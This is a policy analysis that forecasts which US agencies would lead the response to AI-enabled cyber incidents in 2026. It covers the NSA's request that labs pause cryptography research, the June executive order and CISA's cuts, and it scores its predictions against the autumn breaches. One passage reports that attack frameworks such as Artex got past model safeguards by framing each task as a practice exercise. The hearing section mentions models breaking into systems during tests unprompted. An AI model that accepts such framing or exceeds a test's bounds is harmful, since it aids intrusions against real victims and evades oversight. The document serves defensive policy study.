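Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarizes the newspaper's report that the NSA wanted the labs to stop their cryptography research and limit any later work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports the NSA's objection. Both accounts could be accurate, because an agency can ask for a pause in one narrow line of research and still truthfully deny that it is slowing AI.

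The labs neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They restricted access to the findings, said they would not publish their methods, and said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They also defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This seems like the result of a negotiation in which the government got secrecy and the labs kept the right to continue their research.

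No press account mentions a legal order. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, instead reminded the companies of what they had promised in a White House accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. After the Fable letter in June, though, any lab that received a polite request knew what might follow if it refused.

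The labs went to the NSA and CAISI, the offices that understood the problem. None of the accounts mentions CISA before December 2, although CISA is the agency that tells the public what to fix. The NSA's notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but a joint notice from the three offices played down the danger the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. This looks like a coordination failure, but the NSA may have been writing for the people who guard government secrets while the joint notice addressed everyone else. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week, and by Saturday the government and the labs were issuing coordinated statements.

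In a similar case, a forecaster could reasonably expect a private request without a legal order, weeks or months of secrecy, a leak, and conflicting public messages, followed by consistent ones within a few days. These predictions rest on one episode, and much of the account of it comes from unnamed sources. The House Homeland Security Committee hearing on December 10 may not settle much, since none of its four listed witnesses is a serving federal official.

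VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, any outsider's list of procedures will omit some of the most important ones. A forecaster should allow for the possibility that officials have already acted by the time the public hears of a problem.

### The view that ordinary procedures still apply

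Many security specialists think that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change what anyone should do about them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that success would come from "getting the basics right, acting quickly" and treating security as part of running a business. CISA and the NSA were among the publishers, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. In its November report, GAO likewise said that AI increases the reach of traditional attacks, and it included better use of fundamental security practices among its policy options.

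In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, said companies can monitor their agents, limit what they may do and detect odd behavior, as they would with any other risky system. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it came without an explanation of how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

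The 2025 campaign supports this view up to a point. Anthropic wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and the low-skilled attacker in GAO's example needed little more than stolen passwords. A victim of either attack would need to find the intruder, close the hole and change the passwords, as victims always have. CISA's usual triggers would also apply.

But this advice is mostly about defending a network. It does not help an investigator whose evidence is on a developer's servers, or an official who wants a model turned off. CISA's position is also less settled than the June statement suggests. The same statement warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", and by October CISA was describing the test break-ins as partly novel.

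A forecaster can test whether existing procedures fit by asking whether the agencies would have acted differently if a skilled person had carried out the same attack. When criminals or spies use a model as a tool, the agencies mostly would not, so the forecast should start from the inventory of ordinary procedures and adjust the timing and who holds the evidence. When a model breaks out of a test or finds a flaw in encryption, there is often no ordinary procedure to start from, and the forecast should give much more weight to private requests and to whichever office the developer already knows. Even then, CISA's first public advice will probably be the familiar steps of installing updates, checking the logs and turning on a second login step.

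## Who would claim the lead at the end of 2026

When no ordinary procedure fits an incident, the response depends more on who holds the relevant jobs and whom the president trusts. Both changed several times during 2026. In June President Trump gave new AI security tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. In October he announced a White House task force on AI, and in November the National Cyber Director left.

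### How the June order came about

In April 2026, Anthropic confidentially released Mythos Preview, a model that could find critical software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the administration to respond. The Treasury is responsible for banks, so a forecaster could have guessed his stance from his job.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was harder to predict. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent worried Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Cairncross reportedly opposed a more aggressive response. Frazier finds this hard to explain, because Cairncross had told senators he wanted companies and the government to share more information, and the draft order would have helped them do so.

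The president planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Frazier writes that the president reportedly acted at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who claimed to speak for the industry. Sacks argued that the leading labs were already letting the government test their models, and that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew the president would cancel.

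Trump signed a narrower version on June 2. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing* reports that the government's review period for a new model had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) stresses that developers can decline the review.

The bureaucratic politics model explains only part of this. Bessent acted as his job would suggest, but Cairncross reportedly did not, and the man who stopped the May version held no post in charge of AI. Krasner's objection also applies, since the president settled the matter himself and had long favored light regulation. The reports of what each man wanted rely heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had reasons to make Cairncross look slow. Even so, a forecaster in 2026 should include people outside the agencies who can call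 the president.

### What the order assigns

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among several agencies. The due dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

| Who | Task | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Issue directives and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools | July 2 |
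| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| NSA | Decide which models are "covered frontier models", using secret tests of their hacking ability | August 1, for the tests |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary way for developers to give the government early access to those models | August 1 |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

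The clearinghouse is an exchange where AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies can pool what they know about software flaws. The Treasury's job is to keep them from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which patches go out first. CISA already does similar work when it warns the public about flaws and adds them to its catalog. Under the order, it advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse.

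The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA before deciding that a model is covered. The order does not mention the Commerce Department at this step, although Commerce's testing center, CAISI, had worked with the labs for longer. Commerce takes part only in the wider design work, through NIST.

The order preserves each agency's existing legal powers and leaves Directive 41 in place, so the FBI and CISA still formally lead the response to an attack. Its new tasks give the Treasury and the NSA reasons to join the discussion, but no power to command anyone.

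The National Cyber Director appears throughout the order, almost always as someone others must consult. This fits how Congress designed the post. Frazier quotes John Costello and Mark Montgomery's assessment that the law gave the director duties "but few authorities independent of those already vested in the president." The director therefore has influence only while the president listens. The office also has no control over other agencies' cybersecurity spending. The president's budget kept the office at 85 employees and cut its funding by $3 million.

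Frazier proposes that Congress give the national cyber director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, much as it strengthened the US trade representative in the 1970s. A clearer mandate might prevent some disputes, but it would not have protected Cairncross, who held the job legally and still lost the president's confidence.

### What agencies have done since

Outsiders can see only part of the follow-up, because the model tests are secret and the agreements with developers are voluntary. VandeHei's report that officials quietly rejected several unreleased models suggests that some kind of review is under way, though it may be separate from the order. In October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI published their joint advice on containing models.

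In November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). That role matches the Attorney General's part of the order, and it gives the task force a reason to claim any frontier AI cyber incident as a criminal case.

Forecasters should be more cautious about the Treasury's clearinghouse. An earlier White House plan had asked DHS, CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office to create a center for companies to share information about AI threats. In February 2026 it still did not exist, and CISA's Nick Andersen said officials wanted to "get that relationship right," according to Cybersecurity Dive. The clearinghouse overlaps with that center and had a deadline of only 30 days. Before adding the clearinghouse to a procedure inventory, forecasters should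 look for signs that it works, such as named staff, member companies or flaws it has helped fix.

### CISA's position

CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An earlier internal report, described by Utility Dive, counted at least 998 departures and transfers, including 65 forced moves to other agencies. The administration also closed a council where companies and officials could discuss sensitive matters, and ended funding for a center that gave states and cities threat intelligence. Doug Levin, who runs an information-sharing group for schools, told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA's regional staff were often unavailable.

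CISA was also slow to get access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Bessent. In April, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA had no access, while the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. The NSA was using it even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but the agency could not study the model directly. Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside CISA had caused the delay.

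By late May, CISA had still not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Andersen, by then acting director, joined early White House calls about Mythos but reportedly had little influence on what followed. One industry source described the agency as included in the discussions but without a real role.

The administration has given several reasons for shrinking CISA. Its 2025 budget request accused the agency of caring more about censorship than about protecting critical systems. The administration has moved some programs to states and cities and given the National Cyber Director more say over policy. A source familiar with Trump's thinking gave Axios a more personal reason, that he associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who called the 2020 election the most secure ever held. If that is right, a good performance in one incident might not restore the agency's standing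 with him.

Some experts doubted that CISA was protecting infrastructure well even before the cuts, and the cases partly support them. CISA's sensors missed SolarWinds in 2020, and the agency was still waiting for technical details four days after the Colonial attack. But the lost staff may still have been useful despite this weak record of detecting attacks, and the regional offices did work that no other agency has clearly taken over. Many of those warning about the cuts are former officials or companies that used CISA's services, so they have some stake in its recovery.

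CISA plans to grow again. Andersen told employees in the spring that it would hire more than 300 people for essential posts, and by September it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies. Yet the president's budget for the next year proposed cutting as many as 766 positions. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen considered the agency ready to lead its part of the June order. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes Lisa Perdelwitz, a cybersecurity specialist who feared that CISA's new programs would be "administratively complete" without working well.

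The agency also has no permanent director. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, after the November election. At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided saying what the agency needed (Geller 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). Several senators have placed holds on the nomination, which will probably delay a vote until 2027.

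These problems affect some of CISA's work more than the rest. A small, experienced team can still add a flaw to the catalog or publish an advisory, but CISA needs a larger staff to visit hundreds of victims, and it can't win an argument at the White House without a director whom the president trusts.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Jay Clayton

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. He said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and would consult infrastructure operators, AI companies, and religious and public interest groups. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

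Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force. The other main members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. The task force therefore includes both Sacks, the adviser who stopped the May order, and the Treasury secretary, who had wanted it.

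The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. Its definite task is to report on AI's risks and benefits within 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts that period from October 15, when the task force adopted its charter, so the report would be due around February 12, 2027. It also asked the president's council of science advisers at that meeting to assess several risks, including those to cybersecurity and infrastructure.

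CISA is not a member of the White House AI task force, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the day after the announcement. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussion of the group still left CISA out. Experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The White House could still consult CISA privately, and a body that writes reports may not need it. During an attack, though, the operators' existing contacts would mostly be at CISA and the departments for their own sectors.

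Clayton's other new job, as acting National Cyber Director, first went to Kirsten Davies. She had to give it up when the White House decided to nominate her for the permanent post, because a nominee cannot also be the acting director (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). She became a senior adviser in the office.

The task force gives Clayton a third coordinating job. This could reduce turf conflict, since he can settle some disputes without a meeting. But his duty as intelligence chief to protect secret sources conflicts with his responsibility as acting cyber director to see that victims and other agencies get the information they need.

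### The players in December 2026

The table uses the same method as the invented hospital case. Its entries on budgets and blame are partly guesses based on each player's recent record.

| Player | Legal authority | Budget interest | Access to the president | Information held | Blame feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Orders to civilian agencies; advice to everyone else | Stop further cuts | Poor | Victims' reports and traffic on civilian networks | Failing after losing a third of its staff |
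| FBI and Justice | Warrants, seizures and prosecutions | Support for the new AI task force | Good, through the Attorney General | Case files and customer records from developers | Suspects escaping after a leak |
| NSA | Foreign interception; deciding which models are covered | Little at stake in one incident | Through the defense secretary and Clayton | Foreign intelligence and secret model tests | Exposed sources or broken encryption |
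| Treasury | Sanctions, some bank oversight and the clearinghouse | Make the clearinghouse succeed | Strong, though the president surprised Bessent in May | Banks' reports | Panic about banks |
| Commerce | Export restrictions; voluntary model tests | More money for testing | Good | How the models behave | Cutting off customers, as with Fable 5 |
| Jay Clayton | Oversight of intelligence agencies; coordination of cyber policy, without command | Keep the small cyber office funded | Strong | Combined intelligence | A failure while holding every coordinating job |
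| David Sacks | None over a response | None | Strong | What AI companies want | New rules that slow the industry |
| Democratic committee chairs, from January | Hearings, subpoenas and budgets | Restore CISA's funding | Poor | Testimony and leaked documents | Appearing to ignore the danger |

There is some evidence that Clayton fears blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, reports that a breach of a system used by the CIA and Clayton's own intelligence office became public the week of his new appointment.

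The last row is new since the election, when Democrats won both chambers. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects Democrats to investigate the cuts at CISA. They also plan to question AI companies. Johnson reported that Republicans at a December 2 hearing complained instead that the government was not enforcing existing laws. After an attack, the two parties would probably first blame different people, and agencies would choose their words with congressional hearings in mind.

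The dispute most likely to affect victims is between CISA and the Treasury over software flaws. Both have a reason to collect reports from companies and decide which patches matter most. CISA has the older procedure and knows the software makers, while Treasury Secretary Bessent has influence with the president and an order that names the Treasury. A company that finds a dangerous flaw could reasonably report it to either agency or both, and get different advice.

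The NSA might want to keep a model available so that it can watch intruders through their accounts, while Commerce might want to shut off access. The president's order would not settle that disagreement. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but that decision does not allow anyone to withdraw the model. Commerce has shown that it can use export law to force a developer to act.

A dispute over who chairs the meetings is somewhat less likely than it was in the spring. The NSC staff and the National Cyber Director both have a claim to chair the Cyber Response Group, but Clayton is a stronger rival than Cairncross was. The FBI will probably stay out of that dispute as long as nobody interferes with its case.

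The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the disorder in policy on the administration's depleted agencies, conflicting aims on regulation and openness to outside interests. The May episode fits that criticism. But disorder in writing policy does not prove that agencies would respond badly to an attack, because more of that work follows established procedures and fewer decisions reach the president.

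### Five predictions

Suppose that in mid-January 2027 a security company announces that intruders used a frontier model to break into a dozen American banks, utilities and hospitals. Some services have stopped, and the developer has already found and banned the intruders' accounts. The percentages below are judgments based on the table and the past cases.

CISA will probably publish the first federal technical advice, alone or with other agencies, within two days of the announcement (75 percent). It can still do this kind of work without the White House, and it published advice that quickly after SolarWinds and Log4j. The president or a cabinet secretary may well speak to reporters earlier, but that would not count as technical advice. The forecast should shift to the FBI if the attackers demand a ransom, as Colonial's attackers did, and to the NSA if the danger lies in encryption, as it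 did in December.

There is a 70 percent chance that the developer will tell the NSA or CAISI about the intrusions at least a day before it tells CISA. Those offices have worked with the labs on models, while CISA was late to get Mythos. The deadline for scoring this prediction should be the end of 2027, because it may be impossible to check until there is a hearing or a detailed press account. The prediction would be less likely to come true if the developer already shares ordinary software flaws with CISA, or if a final CIRCIA rule covers AI companies. A permanent CISA director who is close to the president would probably matter less at this stage, because whom the developer calls first depends on its existing contacts.

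The White House will probably name one official or department publicly to lead the response within a week (60 percent). It did so within three days of the Colonial attack, but took about two months after SolarWinds, which stopped no public services. Trump also likes to announce new leaders himself. If he names someone, there is about a one in two chance it will be Clayton. Bessent would become the favorite if banks were hit hardest. Clayton's intelligence job counts against him, because many Americans would object to a spy chief running a response inside the country. If services come back within a day, the White House may name nobody.

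Clayton will still be the acting National Cyber Director on January 31, 2027 (80 percent). The Senate has little time left this year, and a nomination it has not acted on normally lapses when the new Congress begins on January 3. The White House says Davies has strong support in industry and government, and a quick vote to confirm him before the holidays would make this prediction wrong. The administration could also give the acting job to somebody else, which is possible because it changed acting directors within days in November. A major attack could push the Senate to move faster, but it could also give Democrats a reason to question Davies at length.

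Within two weeks, a national news outlet will cite unnamed officials describing a dispute between agencies over who should lead (60 percent), but no two agencies will openly claim the lead (85 percent). None of the ten past incidents involved confirmed rival claims, and agencies that answer to the same president have good reason to avoid them. Leaks are more likely than they were under Mayorkas and Neuberger, since the press has already heard about Bessent's impatience with Cairncross and Cairncross's clashes with other officials. A leak becomes less likely if Clayton gets CISA and the Treasury to publish joint advice on the first day, and more likely if victims complain that both have asked them for the same records.

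## Checking the predictions against the attacks of autumn 2026

Nobody can score a forecast about January 2027 yet, but the breaches that US agencies disclosed in October and November 2026 allow an earlier test. By early December the FBI and CISA had published their main warnings and Congress had held a hearing. But anyone who applies the two models to these events in December already knows how they turned out, so predictions published beforehand deserve more credit.

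### Software that runs the attack

The attacks that caused the most alarm used agentic offensive frameworks. The best known is Artex, which press reports trace to a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua. Li offered it free for organizations to test their own defenses. A user types in a goal in plain language, and the software turns it into commands that several AI agents carry out. Artex has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or a cheaper Chinese model.

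Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's alert, dates the release of Artex to July 2026 and its first known misuse to August. Intruders used Artex to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

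Li took the code down on October 8 after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for other people's crimes. The takedown made little difference. Copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation, and the security firm Censys counted over 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed to the internet (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Like a model with public weights, a framework that anyone can copy is hard to recall.

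Italy's cyber agency has described a similar tool in which one agent handed out tasks and checked the results, while five others gathered information, mapped the target, found weaknesses, broke in and kept the access. Once inside one machine, the agents used it to reach others that were not connected to the internet. The tool's built-in instructions got around the model's safety rules by telling it that each task was a practice exercise. The frameworks are free but still take some skill to run, and Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, also quotes an analyst at the security firm Flashpoint who sees criminals on Russian-language forums asking for tutors.

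Some of these attacks may not count as frontier AI cyber incidents. The FBI studied Artex installations that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models. The most common were DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and rarely refuse when a user describes the work as security testing. Cheap models are not necessarily among the most capable, and nobody has published a count of attacks by model. The autumn attacks are therefore a fair test of predictions about how agencies treat attacks run by AI, but not of predictions that depend on the developer being American.

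### Which breaches involved AI

Agencies disclosed many breaches in a few weeks. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, lists breaches at five departments, the CIA, ODNI, the FBI and the federal courts. Press reports connect only a few of these to an AI tool.

| Victim | What is known | Reported link to an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Intruders reached a shared system for analyzing public information | Unnamed sources believe the intruders used Artex |
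| Treasury | Its financial crimes bureau took systems offline | Yes, to the frameworks in general |
| College Board, a nonprofit that runs school exams | Data breach | Yes, to the frameworks in general |
| FBI | Intruders reached a national crime database | None reported |
| Agriculture | Staff took some internal applications offline | None reported |
| Defense, Transportation, Justice and the federal courts | Breaches or attacks disclosed in recent weeks | None reported |

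The evidence on the spy agencies comes from The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Investigators did not know who was responsible, but the article's sources thought the use of Artex was one sign that it might be China. Artex is weak evidence of the attackers' nationality because anyone can download it.

The table probably understates the number of AI-run breaches. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, without naming them. Some of the blank cells may correspond to those incidents.

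The technology outages of November are poor test cases for predictions about AI attacks. Officials said that a national halt to air traffic and a days-long failure of the NSA's classified network were not attacks. They also said that in some cases AI was uncovering flaws that needed quick patching, so AI may have contributed to some of the disruption without any intruder. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) lists an intrusion at the NSA among the recent breaches, but this may be a different event from the outage.

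### The warnings and the official response

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | More than 100 companies call for a "global surge" in AI-powered defense |
| October 4 | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| October 8 | The developer of Artex takes down the code |
| November 13 | The FBI publishes an alert on Artex; Amazon publishes its own study the same day |
| November 16 | Nextgov reports Google's finding that intruders used an AI hacking tool against the US aerospace industry |
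| November 19 | News breaks that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is leaving |
| November 21 | The president appears to confirm the breach of the FBI's crime database |
| November 22 | Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, answers questions about the breaches on television |
| November 24 | The New York Times reports the breach at the spy agencies |
| November 30 | CISA's guide on the frameworks carries this date; Axios reports a new FBI campaign, Countershift |
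| December 1 | FBI Director Kash Patel announces Countershift on social media |
| December 2 | Two House subcommittees hold a hearing |

Companies supplied much of the early detail. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered Google's findings, which Greig says concerned a framework called Cairn. In late November Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used Cairn against universities in Asia and had allegedly found a zero-day with it. Microsoft reported that prominent Chinese state-backed groups were now using Artex. Amazon had also found thieves who stole passwords and keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more.

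Forecast questions need careful wording because the date of an announcement can be ambiguous. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) dates CISA's alert to November 30, as does the alert's web address, but Otto and Greig both report that CISA released it on December 1. Caputo (2026) described Countershift in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* a day before Patel's post. Forecasters could therefore have disagreed about whether a prediction of "before December" was correct.

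Countershift is a 90-day, FBI-led campaign to help companies, utilities and local governments prepare. All 55 FBI field offices take part, with expertise from CISA and the NSA. The campaign's advice covers six topics, including automated defense, stolen machine passwords, tampered software updates, impostors who apply for jobs, and ways to keep operating during an attack. Patel said another aim was to streamline reporting, so that possible intrusions reach people equipped to respond.

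### Who led

Nobody publicly took charge of the response to all the breaches. The FBI led its own campaign and investigated the break-in at its own database. CISA helped civilian agencies and wrote the guide. Clayton, whose intelligence office was one of the victims, was the White House's most visible spokesman. He said of the FBI that "they're dealing with it in the ordinary course."

There is no public report of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House can form one without announcing it, but reporters learned of the Salt Typhoon group in 2024, and by early December 2026 they had been covering the breaches closely for weeks. The entry should therefore be "none known", the wording used for the comparison set.

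Former officials disputed the White House's claim that the effort was coordinated. One told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team". Another, formerly of CISA, expected the administration to leave more of the public explanation to companies. Both spoke anonymously and may have resented the cuts at their old agencies. Still, the office meant to coordinate agencies changed hands twice within days during the disclosures (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*; Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

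### The hearing of December 2

The House Oversight Committee's subcommittees on cybersecurity and on economic growth held the hearing *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Its title referred to AI-enabled incidents in general, but most of the testimony and questions that Johnson describes concerned break-ins by AI companies' own models during tests, such as the one at Hugging Face, rather than the attacks on federal agencies.

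Morgan Plummer, of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to make companies test dangerous models before release and report serious incidents. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, argued that existing law was enough because people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and set the goals, and the law could already hold them responsible for carelessness. Criminal law is less useful, because in many of the test cases nobody had asked the model to break in anywhere. Earlier in the year, Senator Josh Hawley had suggested changing the main hacking statute so that developers could be criminally liable.

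Nick Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, came closer to discussing the agencies. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he used three recent cyber incidents and one outage to argue that Congress needed to shore up the country's institutions. Johnson's account quotes no FBI or CISA official, so the hearing did little to establish which agency knew what, and when. A prediction that Congress would settle such questions quickly would have been wrong.

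### The scorecard

The predictions below come from the two models, the comparison set and press commentary. The third column shows which predictions had a published basis before most of the disclosures, and which ones someone could have made but, as far as is known, no one published.

| Prediction | Basis | In print beforehand? | What had happened by early December | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
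| Each victim agency handles its own breach | Organizational process | Yes, in Directive 41 (2016) | The FBI, the Treasury and Agriculture dealt with their own systems | Right |
| Officials apply familiar categories to the new tools | Organizational process | Yes, in the Five Eyes statement of June 2026 | Both the FBI and CISA did so | Right |
| No early total of victims | Organizational process | In outline, from SolarWinds | CISA declined to say how many federal agencies | Right so far |
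| The FBI and CISA publish a joint advisory | Organizational process | No | They published separately, 17 days apart | Wrong |
| Each agency publishes its own guidance | Bureaucratic politics | No | The FBI did; CISA published with Canada | Partly right |
| The White House forms a formal coordination group | Comparison set | No | None known | Wrong so far |
| The White House prefers a new body to the existing plan | Bureaucratic politics | No | A new task force existed, but it was formed before most of the disclosures | Unclear |
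| The new task force struggles to work with infrastructure operators | Bureaucratic politics | Yes, on November 2 | No public evidence either way | Unclear |
| Technical warnings come out faster than in the past | Organizational process, adjusted for AI | No | The FBI's alert came about three months after the first known misuse | Wrong |
| The model's developer acts first | Organizational process, adjusted for AI | No | Cloud and security companies gave most of the early warnings | Mostly wrong |

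#### The predictions that came true

The predictions that came true were easy to make. Directive 41 leaves a breached agency to run its own recovery, so agencies following the rules would act as they did. The rational actor model, which treats the government as a single sensible decision-maker, fits the result just as well, because the people who run a network usually know best how to repair it.

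The same problem applies to officials' use of familiar categories. CISA wrote that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use. In its alert, the FBI sorted what Artex does into the phases of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking methods that predates it. The organizational process model predicts that officials will use old categories, but they may also have used them because they were correct. Several security specialists whom Zurier interviewed thought they were. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, said attackers still go after exposed services, unpatched systems and accounts with too much access.

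Agencies also adapted somewhat, which the model would not predict. The FBI noted that Artex is noisy and may set off alarms, but moves too fast for defenders to coordinate a response. Countershift's advice on automated defense and operating through an attack responds to that problem. Louis Eichenbaum, of the security company ColorTokens, took its practical point to be that organizations should decide in advance who has the authority to act.

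The missing total is more informative. After SolarWinds, the government took about two months to settle on one. This time there may never be a comparable total, because the breaches had no single tampered product in common. Incident response companies told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more break-ins over the past month than a year earlier, but that figure doesn't show what share were at federal agencies. CISA may also have a count that it is keeping secret.

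#### The joint advisory that did not appear

By the *t* − 1 rule, a forecaster should have expected a joint FBI and CISA warning on Artex, even though separate warnings from separate agencies look like a success for both models. The FBI and CISA had published joint advisories after Colonial, Log4j and MOVEit. They had also worked with others on AI. In the spring of 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith noted, the US government and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued advice on using AI agents safely. CISA promoted it under the heading of "partners". The October advice on containing models was also joint.

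The bureaucratic politics model may explain the split in October. The FBI wants victims to call it early, as Colonial did. CISA's pending rule would send many companies' reports to CISA instead, so the FBI has reason to build its own relationships with companies now. Patel's remark about streamlining reporting fits this explanation. But nobody is known to have predicted the split, and an explanation made afterward is weak evidence for the model. Alternatively, CISA's guide may simply have taken longer to write. An FBI flash alert is a routine list of the technical signs of an attack, while CISA's guide gave general advice on defense. CISA also had no new flaw to add to its catalog, so it had no trigger or deadline.

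The split was also incomplete. CISA prepared its guide with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the FBI named CISA and the NSA as contributors to Countershift. A forecast of "separate guidance" would need to specify whether guidance prepared with a foreign partner counts as separate.

#### How quickly agencies shared information

Some evidence suggests that information moved well. The FBI's alert included the technical signs that defenders need to search their networks, as well as the finding about break-ins in under three hours. Greig's later article attributes that finding to Canadian officials, so either the FBI was using Canadian work by November 13 or both were relying on the same investigation. In the last week of November, cyber agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany published similar descriptions of the same kind of attack.

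None of this shows how quickly American agencies told each other about their own breaches. The evidence would be in internal messages, which usually become public only through an inspector's review, if at all. A prediction that agencies would be slow to share this information would therefore have to remain untested.

Intruders had been misusing Artex since August, and the tool's developer acknowledged the abuse on October 8, but the FBI didn't issue its alert until five weeks later. Harry Thomas, of the security company Frenos, told Zurier, "I think we're late," and wanted the fourth company to hear what had happened to the first three. John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, thought the government was doing its job, which he compared to a weather station's. They disagreed partly because Thomas wanted warnings specific enough to stop the next break-in, while Strand was satisfied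 with general ones.

#### Groups, task forces and developers

The comparison set would have misled a forecaster about the coordination group. Several agencies had been breached, and there were early hints of Chinese involvement in at least one case, much as in the three past incidents that led to a group. A group therefore looked more likely than not, but none formed. One reason may be that officials never treated the breaches as one incident. The breaches had no confirmed culprit or shared flaw, and both spies and criminals were using the same free software. If so, the better lesson from the set is that groups form around a named campaign rather than a popular tool.

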